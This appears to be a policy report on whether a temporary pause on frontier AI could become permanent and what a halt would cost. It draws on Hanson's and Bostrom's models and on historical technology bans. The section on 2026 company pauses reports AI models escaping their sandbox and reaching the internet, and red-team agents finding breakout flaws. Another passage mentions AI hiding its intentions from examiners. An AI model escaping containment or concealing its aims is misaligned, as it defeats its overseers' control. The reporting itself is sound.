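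Amodei (2026) opposes a full pause, calling it "infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He also supports limits on sales of advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that Amodei thinks America's lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Lifland replies that the lead is far shorter than the many years he thinks safety requires. Semafor reports a different objection to Plan A, from people who want AI to advance faster and dismiss the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity.

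None of these objections depends on a window closing. Alexander, who supports slowing down, takes that danger more seriously than anyone else in this debate. He writes that societies that block too much technology can sink into a pessimism that is almost impossible to escape. He also counts collapsing fertility among the dangers that grow while AI is delayed, and concludes that a delay should last "decades and not centuries".

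Alexander has more pressing reasons not to go too slowly. Arms-control agreements tend to break down, and he expects that an AI agreement would too if it achieved nothing for fifty years. The plan estimates that inspectors would miss about 1.5% of existing chips, and that a country hiding those chips could use them to build a dangerously powerful AI in somewhat more than a decade. As chips and algorithms improve, a computer of the size universities own might eventually be enough. All three problems would probably undermine a slowdown within decades, long before Hanson's window closed.

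A country that pauses alone has even less time. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. If China joined but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, developers in another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A halt could last for decades only if almost every government took part or submitted to it.

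### What a complete halt would cost

Hanson warned on Overcoming Bias that policies to slow AI would make his deadline harder to meet, but he did not calculate by how much. The figures below are this report's own calculations from his formula. They assume that AI research stops completely for the first *d* years while the rest of the economy grows as before. This is harsher than the slowdowns Amodei and the AI Futures Project propose, since both would let AI research continue.

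In Hanson's model, the research done in *T* years of growth is proportional to 2^(*T*/*D*) − 1, where *D* is the economy's doubling time. The halt removes the part that falls in the first *d* years, which is proportional to 2^(*d*/*D*) − 1. Subtracting the second amount from the first, and converting the difference back into years-equivalent, gives

remaining budget = *D* × log₂(2^(*T*/*D*) − 2^(*d*/*D*) + 1)

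With Hanson's values of 23.9 for *D* and 73.3 for *T*, 2^(*T*/*D*) is 8.38. For a two-year halt, 2^(*d*/*D*) is 1.06, and the remaining budget is 23.9 × log₂(8.32), or 73.05. The halt reduces the budget by about a quarter of a year-equivalent.

The formula works only for halts of up to 30 years, because Hanson's economy peaks at year 30. A 50-year halt also removes the first 20 years of decline. On the same scale, the 30 years of growth account for 1.39 of the 8.38 and the 20 years of decline for 1.24. That leaves 5.75, and 23.9 × log₂(5.75) is about 60.4 years-equivalent.

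| Complete halt | Comparison | Share of remaining AI research lost | Cost in years-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Amodei's "extra year or two" | 0.8% | 0.25 |
| 10 years | Plan A's delay of superintelligence | 4.6% | 1.4 |
| 14 years | A halt from 2026 to 2040 | 6.8% | 2.1 |
| 30 years | A halt until Hanson's peak | 19% | 6.2 |
| 50 years | A ban lasting several decades | 36% | 12.9 |

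An early halt would lose relatively little research because most research would come later, from a larger economy. After 73 years of uninterrupted growth, the economy would be more than eight times its present size, and a year of research would produce about as much as eight years do now. A two-year halt now would therefore lose about as much research as a three-month halt at the end of that period.

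For the same reason, the last column understates the loss from long halts. A 50-year halt reduces the years-equivalent by 18% but the research by 36%.

The chance that a halt would permanently prevent AGI depends on how much research AGI still needs. A ten-year halt reduces the total achievable research from 73.3 to 71.9 years-equivalent, so it would prevent AGI only if AGI needs an amount between those two figures. If every requirement from 0 to 100 years-equivalent were equally likely, the chance of this would be 1.4%. It would be 0.25% for a two-year halt and about 13% for a 50-year halt.

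A halt could lose more research under other assumptions. If the world economy peaked today instead of in 30 years, research would be at its most productive now. Only 43 years-equivalent would remain, and a ten-year halt would lose 2.8 of them, or 11% of all remaining research. The calculation also assumes that researchers could resume where they stopped, although some of their skills might fade during a long halt.

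The weakest assumption is that AI research grows at the same rate as the world economy. Investment in AI has grown far faster, which suggests that each of the next few years may contribute much more to AI progress than an average later year. If so, an early halt could set AI back much more than the table suggests.

### Forecasts of AGI

Most current forecasts put AGI decades before Hanson's deadline of about 2097. The AI Futures Project forecasts superintelligence in 2030 if governments do not intervene. MIRI's governance team cites independent experts whose median estimates for when AI will be able to automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033.

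Some specialists expect to wait longer. In *AGI is still 30 years away*, a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put AGI in 2045 or later. Both had worked on AI forecasts at the research organisation Epoch AI before founding Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Besiroglu compared talk of an "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a horsepower explosion, when changes in farming, transport, law and finance mattered as well as engines.

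Recent progress makes the earlier dates hard to dismiss. Amodei notes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI took only four years to go from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. But this is evidence about coding alone, while AGI would have to do nearly all intellectual work, and Amodei heads a company that sells AI for coding.

Even the latest of these dates would leave time for a long halt. In the next table, the halt begins at the end of 2026, and each year until the forecast date counts as one year-equivalent of AI research.

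| AGI without a halt | After a 2-year halt | After a 14-year halt | After a 50-year halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2032 | 2043 | 2078 |
| 2033 | 2035 | 2045 | 2080 |
| 2045 | 2046 | 2054 | 2091 |

If AGI was otherwise due in 2045, a 14-year halt would delay it by only nine years, because a larger economy would support more research once the halt ended. AGI would still arrive in every case, so the only loss would come from the delay. But a forecast of AGI in 2030 assumes four years of research at today's exceptional pace, and that pace may not be possible later.

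### How long can computing power keep growing?

Epoch AI estimates that the computing power used in the largest training runs grows four- to fivefold a year. Better algorithms add the equivalent of another threefold increase each year. The world economy takes 24 years to double, so it cannot pay for this growth in computing power indefinitely.

A rough calculation shows when the limit might come. NVIDIA's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, a level GPT-4 was the first model to pass, would take about 3,200 of these chips 90 days at 40% of full speed. The chips would cost about $100 million and draw about 2 megawatts. The assumptions are that training runs grow 4.5-fold each year from 2023, and that each year's chips do 40% more computing for the same money and electricity.

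| Year | Cost of the chips for one run | Power for the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.1 billion | 2 megawatts |
| 2028 | $35 billion | 0.8 gigawatts |
| 2030 | $360 billion | 8 gigawatts |
| 2033 | $12 trillion | 270 gigawatts |

The 2030 run would be enormous but perhaps possible, since a company can use the same chips for many purposes. The chips for the 2033 run would cost about a tenth of the world's annual output and need about half as much power as the United States generates. Growth at this rate must therefore slow by the early 2030s. The assumptions are crude, but the date doesn't depend much on them. If chips were ten times cheaper, the limit would come only two years later.

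Chip supply could slow the growth sooner. MIRI notes that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Electricity is also becoming a constraint, since the largest data centres already use as much as a power plant generates.

Funding shows less sign of running out. The Straits Times reported that Anthropic's stock-market debut in November 2026 broke records. Its shares later fell below their initial price of $83, then recovered to about $99. This shows that investors still want to own AI companies, but not that they would pay for another tenfold increase in spending.

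AI progress might stay fast even after growth in computing power slows. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If that effect grows, AI could make up for some of the lost growth in computing. But AI systems that do research also need chips, so a shortage of computing would limit them too.

### Would a pause lose this burst of progress or store it?

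Each year, computing power grows 4.5-fold and algorithms improve threefold, which together make training 13.5 times as effective. On a logarithmic scale, where equal multiples count as equal progress, computing power accounts for 58% of this gain and algorithms for 42%. If computing power stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, the progress now made in one year would take about 2.4 years.

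Algorithms might improve more slowly if computing stopped growing, because researchers often need large experiments to discover and test better ones. If nine-tenths of algorithmic progress depends on growth in computing, progress that now takes a year would take about 24 years without that growth.

Suppose AGI is four years away at today's pace, computing power can grow for exactly four more years, and a ten-year pause begins today.

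| What happens | Years until AGI |
|---|---|
| No pause | 4 |
| Computing resumes its growth after the pause | 14 |
| Computing never resumes its growth, but algorithms improve as before | 19 |
| Computing never resumes its growth, and nine-tenths of algorithmic progress stops too | 105 |

The pause is dangerous only in the last case. The 105 years would run far past the population peak, and research in a shrinking economy might never reach AGI. So if a pause also permanently ended growth in computing, someone who expects AGI by 2030 because of that growth would have more to lose from the pause than Hanson's formula suggests.

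But a limit on what the world can afford to spend on AI does not set a deadline for reaching it. If spending can never exceed a certain share of world output, developers who pause well below that limit can increase their spending towards it later. After ten years of economic growth at Hanson's rate, the maximum amount they could spend would be a third higher.

A pause can also create an overhang of unused computing power or methods that allows fast progress once the pause ends. If chips improved by 40% a year throughout a ten-year ban on large training runs, the same money would buy 29 times as much computing power at the end. If algorithms also kept improving threefold a year, the first unrestricted run could produce roughly 5.5 years of progress at today's pace all at once. If nine-tenths of the algorithmic work had stopped for lack of large experiments, that run would produce roughly 1.7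 years of progress.

Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland's model provides the most direct estimate of how such a delay affects progress. He estimates that a six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days if other research continued, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher, so the company would recover about 95% of the lost time. He estimates that making each new model wait 14 days before working on its successors would delay progress by two to four weeks, because it would slow every round of improvement.

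These results come from a model, not observations, and cover periods of weeks. A company can spend six weeks improving code and planning experiments, but over ten years its researchers would run out of useful work that didn't require new AI models. How much progress accumulated during a long pause would depend on what work the rules allowed.

MIRI's agreement is designed to let little overhang, or unused progress in chips and algorithms, build up. It limits training runs and also restricts research on more efficient chips, ways of manufacturing them and better training methods. Without those research restrictions, algorithms that improved threefold a year would make a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP as effective as one of 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years. The limit would soon stop working, and AI could advance suddenly when it ended. An agreement that prevents that jump, which some people fear, also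 gives up the stored progress that reassures people worried about missing the window. Alexander doubts that governments could completely stop chips and algorithms from improving without authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown.

Even without stored progress, most of what makes rapid growth possible could survive a pause. MIRI would let approved chip factories continue under inspection, and people would still need chips to run existing AI. Specialised skills are at more risk because few companies have them. If engineers could not work on better manufacturing methods for several decades, their successors might need years to regain the expertise.

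Investors might also lose interest. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, says that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning that news of its six-week training delay broke. The post takes this as a sign that the market did not see the delay as costly, though it acknowledges that index funds had to buy the shares that day. The reaction to a six-week delay is weak evidence about a ten-year ban, which could bankrupt companies that had borrowed to build data centres. Funding for AI collapsed in the 1970s and again around 1990, and it returned both times, though slowly the second time. This suggests that a ten-year pause would mostly postpone the burst of progress rather than end it. A ban of several decades that also stopped work on chips would be much more likely to end it.

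## Could a temporary slowdown become permanent?

A pause of a few years would use up little of the window of progress if it ended. Governments and scientists have lifted some restrictions on new technology within a few years and kept others for half a century. The short pauses ended after the people involved soon agreed on safety rules under which work could resume. In the cases where restrictions lasted, public opposition to the technology was usually strong, or few people had much to gain from a repeal. A worldwide ban on advanced AI could last for decades, but rivalry between companies and between countries would make it harder to maintain than most earlier bans.

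### Why a ban might not end

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) warns that a moratorium presented as brief might become "a de facto permaban". Governments might also keep extending it without ever calling it permanent.

A September 2023 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that have no fixed end date and delay advanced AI by more than ten years, compared with leaving developers alone. Governments could ban AI outright, as many have banned human cloning, keep extending a temporary pause, or set safety rules so strict that nobody could meet them. The essayist also considered a permanent ban, but did not find it particularly plausible.

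Regulators have more to fear from approving a dangerous technology than from blocking a useful one. *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, by the AI research group AI Impacts, notes that regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong, but get little credit when it goes well and are not held responsible for failing to approve something good. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, gives a possible example. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. Researchers lost some thirty years of trials, though the ban cannot account for all those deaths, since there is still no licensed vaccine about two decades after it ended.

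A ban that lasts until someone proves AI safe might never end. An AI system might hide its intentions even from people who examine it closely, so one essayist doubted that developers could prove safety within decades without a breakthrough in understanding how these systems work internally. Demanding proof can also block the research needed to provide it. Opponents of cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight object to experiments because nobody has shown the technique to be safe, but according to AI Impacts, that evidence is missing because opponents have stopped even small experiments. Developers could more easily meet a standard of acceptably low risk, though people would argue about what is acceptable.

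The longer a ban lasts, the fewer people remain who could restart the work. When engineers and investors move to other industries, they also stop lobbying for the old one. Technologies usually become cheaper as people build more of them. AI Impacts reports that nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970, when regulation and public opposition began to raise costs and reduce the number of new plants, so engineers had fewer chances to learn. Heninger points out in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023) that countries building reactors today still use designs from before 1970. China's experimental molten-salt reactor produces 2 megawatts of heat and copies the approach of an American one that produced 7 megawatts in the 1960s.

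Other groups would gain from keeping the ban. The essayist expected that people who feared losing their jobs to AI might defend a pause that others had introduced for safety reasons. Companies allowed to sell existing AI might do the same, much as printers' guilds resisted better presses in Mokyr's account of Cardwell's law.

Enforcement could also outlast the reasons for it. Bostrom thinks a strict worldwide treaty is at particular risk of becoming permanent, because it would leave no country where AI development could continue. He thinks that if such a system held for centuries, people might come to see technological stagnation as natural and desirable.

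A ban could become permanent even if everyone meant to lift it one day. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who has decided to get into cold water but keeps putting it off, because people give immediate discomfort far more weight than later discomfort. Leaders could also delay AI indefinitely without this bias. If they are always fairly young and healthy, they can expect to live for decades, so they may prefer to wait for a safer system. By the time they are old, younger leaders with the same reasons for waiting have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more concerned if one dominant power or an international body controls the timing.

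### How long a renewable ban might last

These pressures could make a ban permanent only if they kept reducing the chance of lifting it. MIRI's draft treaty would have governments review the ban every three years. If each review had the same nonzero chance of ending the ban, the ban would almost certainly end eventually.

| Chance that a review ends the ban | Chance that the ban lasts more than 48 years | Chance that it lasts more than 99 years |
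|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.002% | Almost zero |
| 20% | 3% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 19% | 3% |
| 5% | 44% | 18% |

Under the forecasts and assumptions in the previous section, AGI would still arrive after a 50-year halt, so only a longer ban could permanently prevent it. A ban that long is unlikely if each review has a one in five chance of ending it, but quite likely if the chance is one in twenty.

If every review has the same chance of lifting the ban, the ban is certain to end eventually. But if the chance starts at 20% and each review has nine-tenths the chance of the one before, there is about a 12% probability that the ban never ends. Habit and the loss of expertise would lower the chance over time, while cheaper computing and growing rivalry would raise it. Earlier restrictions give some idea of which effect is stronger.

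| Technology | Restriction | Start | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Voluntary halt to certain experiments | July 1974 | Ended in February 1975 |
| Gain-of-function research | US pause on federal funding | October 2014 | Ended in December 2017 |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Three-month shutdown of the oldest reactors | March 2011 | Became a complete phase-out |
| Nuclear power in Italy | Referendum against it | November 1987 | No nuclear plant has run since 1990 |
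| Nuclear power in the United States | Increasingly strict safety rules | About 1970 | Very few new reactors since the 1980s |
| Supersonic flight | US ban on civil flights over land | 1973 | President Trump ordered its repeal in June 2025 |
| Heritable genome editing | Bans in more than 70 countries | 1990s or earlier in some countries | Most remain in force |

### Two pauses that ended

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that someone might create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes from cancer-causing viruses. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. The group agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions such as sealed laboratories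 and weakened bacteria, while a few of the most dangerous experiments should wait.

The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA research lasted about seven months. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years as the feared accidents failed to happen. Scientists made human insulin in bacteria in 1978, and the FDA approved it in 1982, so the loss from the pause was probably small. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own three-month halt on some of this research in 1976. It extended the halt once, then let the work resume under local safety rules in early 1977. Extending a pause does not always mean it is becoming permanent.

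The pause on gain-of-function research lasted longer. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading between mammals. The pause stopped 21 projects, and the NIH later exempted ten of them. It ended in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing such projects one by one. The direct loss was about three years of work on the remaining projects, though other scientists may have avoided the field because of the uncertainty.

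Governments can start a new pause after ending an earlier one. In May 2025, after the COVID-19 pandemic had renewed suspicion of gain-of-function research, President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for its most dangerous forms until the government had a stricter policy.

Scientists played a large part in writing the rules that ended both pauses, and many of them wanted to do the research. Both pauses also covered a narrow set of experiments, so the loss was limited and people could agree on specific precautions. A halt to frontier AI would cover far more valuable work, and researchers disagree about which precautions would be enough.

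### Nuclear power

Germany is the essayist's main example of a pause that became permanent. In March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel ordered the country's oldest reactors to shut for three months, but they never reopened. That summer parliament voted to close all the others by the end of 2022, and the last three shut in April 2023 after a short extension during an energy crisis.

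But Germany had already passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Merkel's government had postponed the phase-out only a few months before Fukushima, so the three-month pause returned the country to a policy that many voters had long supported. A pause on AI would likewise be more likely to become a permanent ban if a majority already wanted one. Bostrom similarly argues that a moratorium is more likely to last if it grows out of a broad political movement against AI than if officials introduce it for practical reasons.

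Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the last plants closed in 1990. The government later planned to build new ones, but voters rejected the plan in June 2011, three months after the Fukushima accident. In 2025 the government approved a draft law to bring nuclear power back. Two accidents abroad helped keep Italy without nuclear power for more than three decades.

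Nuclear power stalled in the United States without ever being banned. In 1973 the country's Atomic Energy Commission expected it to provide 55.8% of electricity by 2000, but its share has been about 20% since the late 1980s. No reactor whose construction began after 1978 entered service until 2023. Heninger blames a "regulatory ratchet", in which safety rules keep getting stricter until new plants are no longer economical. AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight has made American plants ten times as expensive to build.

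Regulation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. After the oil crisis of 1973, demand for electricity grew much more slowly than utilities had expected, and high interest rates raised the cost of projects that take many years to build. Utilities were already cancelling orders before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which regulators approved in 2012, opened about seven years late and cost more than twice the original budget. The earlier decline may have caused part of that overrun, because few American companies still had experience building reactors. France built more than 50 reactors from the 1970s onwards, so the technology could succeed where a government strongly supported it.

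AI Impacts' *Resisted technological temptations* roughly estimates that countries that held back nuclear power lost $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, including some lives that cleaner air would have saved. These losses were large but far short of civilisation-wide stagnation. If AGI could do most of what its supporters hope, a ban of the same length would cause far greater losses.

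### Supersonic flight

In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over land because of sonic booms. The rule had no end date. In June 2025, 52 years later, President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal it within 180 days and to finish new noise standards for supersonic aircraft within two years. The order could not lift the ban by itself, since the FAA has to issue new rules.

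The ban probably wasn't the main reason supersonic travel failed. Congress had stopped funding an American supersonic airliner in 1971, two years before the ban. The British-French Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic, where the ban did not apply, from 1976 until 2003. Only two airlines bought it, partly because it used so much fuel per passenger. If regulation had been the only obstacle, companies would probably have built a successor for ocean routes.

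Even so, the ban made the economics worse, because manufacturers that could not sell aircraft for routes such as New York to Los Angeles had fewer sales over which to spread their development costs. Engineers also had less reason to work on making sonic booms quieter. When a ban weakens demand, few companies still have a strong interest in ending it.

### Heritable genome editing

Heritable genome editing makes changes to an embryo's DNA that later generations would inherit. A European convention prohibited it in 1997, long before anyone could do it precisely, and more than 70 countries now ban its use to start a pregnancy. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and scientists around the world condemned the experiment.

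The American restriction is formally temporary. Since 2015, Congress has added a clause to its annual spending law that stops the FDA from considering any application to try the technique. The clause would lapse without renewal, but Congress has kept renewing it. An end date therefore does little to stop a temporary ban from becoming permanent when renewal is easy and ending the ban would require someone to defend an unpopular technology.

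Patients have probably lost little so far from the bans on heritable editing. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested instead, and editing embryos is not yet reliable enough to be safe. Work on edits that affect only the patient has continued, and in 2023 regulators approved the first treatment based on the CRISPR editing tool, for sickle-cell disease and a related blood disorder. The loss would grow if heritable editing became safe and the bans remained.

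Grace finds it notable that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it could make them more competitive and, as far as she knows, they have no explicit agreement against it. This is some of the best evidence that competing countries sometimes hold back from a useful technology. But the benefits of edited children would take decades to appear, while a company that trains a better AI model can sell it within months.

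### Progress in the rest of the economy

The technologies that people held back for a long time had substitutes. Countries without nuclear power burned coal and gas or built wind farms, and passengers crossed America in subsonic planes. Heninger similarly expects progress to continue in other industries during a long AI pause. He says people could still develop fusion and colonise space, and notes that the whole information sector is only about 5.5% of the American economy.

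Heninger was partly answering Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023), in which Scott Alexander called a future without AI "short and grim" because of dangers such as engineered pandemics and economic decline. Heninger replied that none of these dangers posed close to a 50% chance of death or dystopia within a century. His argument is convincing for a pause of about 50 years, the length of most of the global pauses he studied. But over several centuries, a shrinking population could leave too few human researchers to keep other technologies advancing, and by then there might be no substitute for AI.

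### Would rivalry end a ban?

The essayist thought that rivalry would make a long AI ban very hard to maintain. Governments would benefit from agreeing on a minimum tax on capital, but tax havens persist because each one gains by undercutting the rest. A country could gain far more by breaking an AI ban. The essayist thought that a country that developed AGI alone might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

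A ban on AI development would become easier to evade as computing got cheaper. The price of computing has halved about every two to three years since 1945. Even if governments raised the cost of chips by 1,000%, hardware progress could cancel the increase in about ten years. One essayist concluded that keeping a ban in place for more than a few decades would probably require a worldwide police state.

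The essayist fears that a long ban would require a police state and that progress would be lost permanently, but these fears partly offset each other. If governments would need a police state to keep a ban for more than a few decades, then without one the ban would end, and most of the loss would be delay. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on the essay, thought that people and governments would almost certainly give up the pause before they accepted totalitarian rule. The risk of permanent loss therefore comes mainly from a ban that lasts without such extreme measures.

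Heninger thinks a ban could make a slowdown last about 50 years. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and when regulation destroys such a cluster, other countries usually fail to replace it. American rules seem to have slowed nuclear research worldwide, even though they applied only in the United States. AI also depends on a few companies that make the most advanced chips and equipment. If talent and money moved to other industries, training methods would improve much more slowly, so it would take longer than the essayist feared for AI to become cheap enough for anyone to build.

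Heninger meant this to reassure people who think a long pause would require a dictatorship. But it should worry those who fear missing the window, because a ban that needs only ordinary regulation is easier to keep in place. He says there is much less historical evidence about pauses of 1,000 years. He argues that an institution could last that long only if it kept persuading people, especially elites, that it was worth having.

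Grace likewise argues that people often choose to slow valuable technologies, including nuclear energy, fracking, geoengineering and genetically modified food. She also argues that economic incentives are weaker than many people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria. About 300,000 Americans a year were dying of bacterial diseases, but nobody made a serious effort to turn the mould into a drug until 1939.

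Grace uses these examples to show that slowing AI is possible, but they also weaken the claim that competition would soon end a ban. But people slowed most of the technologies on her list without stopping them everywhere. She also criticises treating every force as either zero or unlimited, for example by assuming that a delay is worthless if it cannot last for ever. The same criticism applies to assuming that a ban must last for ever because it is hard to lift.

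Grace and Heninger both chose cases in which people restrained a technology. One reader of Heninger's post objected that it left out failed bans, many of them on things people can make secretly with few resources. A fair estimate of how often bans last would have to include those too.

Military competition has broken several such restraints. The 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests collapsed in September 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and the United States followed two weeks later. The essayist counts the moratorium among the pauses that became lasting bans because a treaty followed in 1963, but that treaty banned tests only in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Both countries could keep developing weapons by testing underground. France and China did not join the treaty, and France continued to test in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980. The Soviet Union also signed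 the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

The incentives to develop AI are stronger than those for most technologies that governments have held back. AI Impacts points out that the benefits of nuclear power, such as cleaner air, go largely to the public, while AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create. In 2023 Heninger thought that few policymakers expected AI to transform economic growth, so they might give it up as they had given up other useful technologies. That outcome seems less likely now that President Trump treats AI as a race to be won. A worldwide ban on AI is therefore less likely to last 50 years than one would expect from the history of nuclear power or genome editing alone.

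### The company pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its training twice in 2026. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that the company did so in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on models it was preparing to release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August.

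OpenAI stopped training its most capable models in September after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them reach the internet, and OpenAI fixed these and blocked internet access before training resumed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in an earlier review. OpenAI said it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not checked the patches.

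Anthropic's pause has not yet ended. Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January 2027. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. No accident prompted the delay. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) adds that Anthropic had also postponed full internal use of a frontier model and recently suspended public releases of new ones. Anthropic used the time to move staff to safety work and fix more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

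Competition limits how long a company can wait. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei describing six weeks as substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says they usually lead Chinese models by no more than 6 to 12 months. Anthropic waits only 14 days before using each new frontier model to help build its successors, much less than Amodei recommends. UNN attributes the difference to pressure from competitors and investors.

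Bostrom describes this type of pause as a frontrunner using up its lead. He considers it unlikely to become permanent because it ends when a competitor catches up. A treaty would deliberately remove that limit by holding competitors back too. The companies also kept their researchers and chips, so those pauses did not test whether expertise would disperse or whether new groups would defend a ban. OpenAI's quick return to training is therefore weak evidence that governments would end a worldwide halt on time.

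The company pauses are more useful as evidence about the conditions for restarting. OpenAI could repair a security fault and then test whether its agents could still escape. Anthropic's condition depends more on judgement, and the company both makes that judgement and loses from every extra week of waiting. Under a treaty, officials would have to decide whether superintelligence was safe enough to build. They would lose little by waiting but would take much of the blame if they were wrong.

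A shorter agreement could avoid some of this danger. Bostrom suggests that if American and Chinese projects were almost level, both governments could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest data centres were idle. Each side would keep the ability to restart and have a reason to do so once the period ended. This agreement would be less likely than MIRI's treaty to become permanent, but it would give researchers much less time to make AI safe.

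## How much risk should people alive today accept to avoid delay?

Someone who dies in the ninth year of a ten-year pause will never use a treatment that arrives in the eleventh, so what is only a delay for humanity is a permanent loss for that person. In his working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom calculates how large a risk of extinction would be worth accepting to avoid such losses. In his simplest model, the limit is 97%. When he adds the option of waiting for AI to become safer, many of his results favour a pause of months or years before launch. The results depend heavily on his choice to count only people alive today, and on a death rate about three times the real one.

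Bostrom uses the person-affecting view, which counts only the interests of people who exist now. The impersonal view also counts people who may exist in the future, and he leaves it for later work. He also sets aside questions he calls arcane, such as whether we live in a simulation.

Bostrom compares building superintelligence to surgery, while some other writers compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but without the operation the disease will eventually kill him. In response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Bostrom says one could equally say that "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects a successful superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

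### Launching now or never

Suppose people must either launch superintelligence at once or never launch it. Without it, Bostrom assumes, the average person has 40 years left, because world life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. About 0.07% of healthy people in their early twenties die each year in rich countries, and at that constant rate a person would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies immediately. With *x* as the probability of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

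(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any *x* below about 97.1%. The general condition is

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

The hazard rate, or the chance per year that a living person dies, is *m*₀ before AGI and *m*₁ after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before AGI and *q*₁ afterwards. If the hazard rate never changes, life expectancy is one divided by that rate, so life expectancies of 40 years before AGI and 1,400 years afterwards give *m*₀ = 1/40 and *m*₁ = 1/1,400.

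| Life expectancy after a successful launch | Limit if life is no better | Limit if life is twice as good | Limit if life is ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

If AI added only 20 years to the average life without improving its quality, the limit would fall to one in three. So the limit exceeds 90% only if AI makes lives far longer or far better.

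Bostrom adds that people could tolerate an even higher chance of misaligned superintelligence, since it might not kill everyone. But a commenter on the paper's LessWrong version suggested that some failures would be worse than death. AI might, for example, let a few powerful people keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If every failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as the years after a success would be good, the highest acceptable chance of failure would be about 49%.

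### Choosing when to launch

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer. In the next model, Bostrom supposes that a launch today would fail with probability *p*₀ and that safety work reduces this risk by a fixed fraction *g* each year. Meanwhile people keep dying at the rate *m*₀. If the launch takes place after *t* years, the average person can expect to live for

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

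where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*) expresses the yearly fall in risk as a continuous rate. The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. The part after it multiplies the chance of living until the launch by the chance that the launch succeeds and by 1,400 years. Life expectancy is highest when

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln(*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁))

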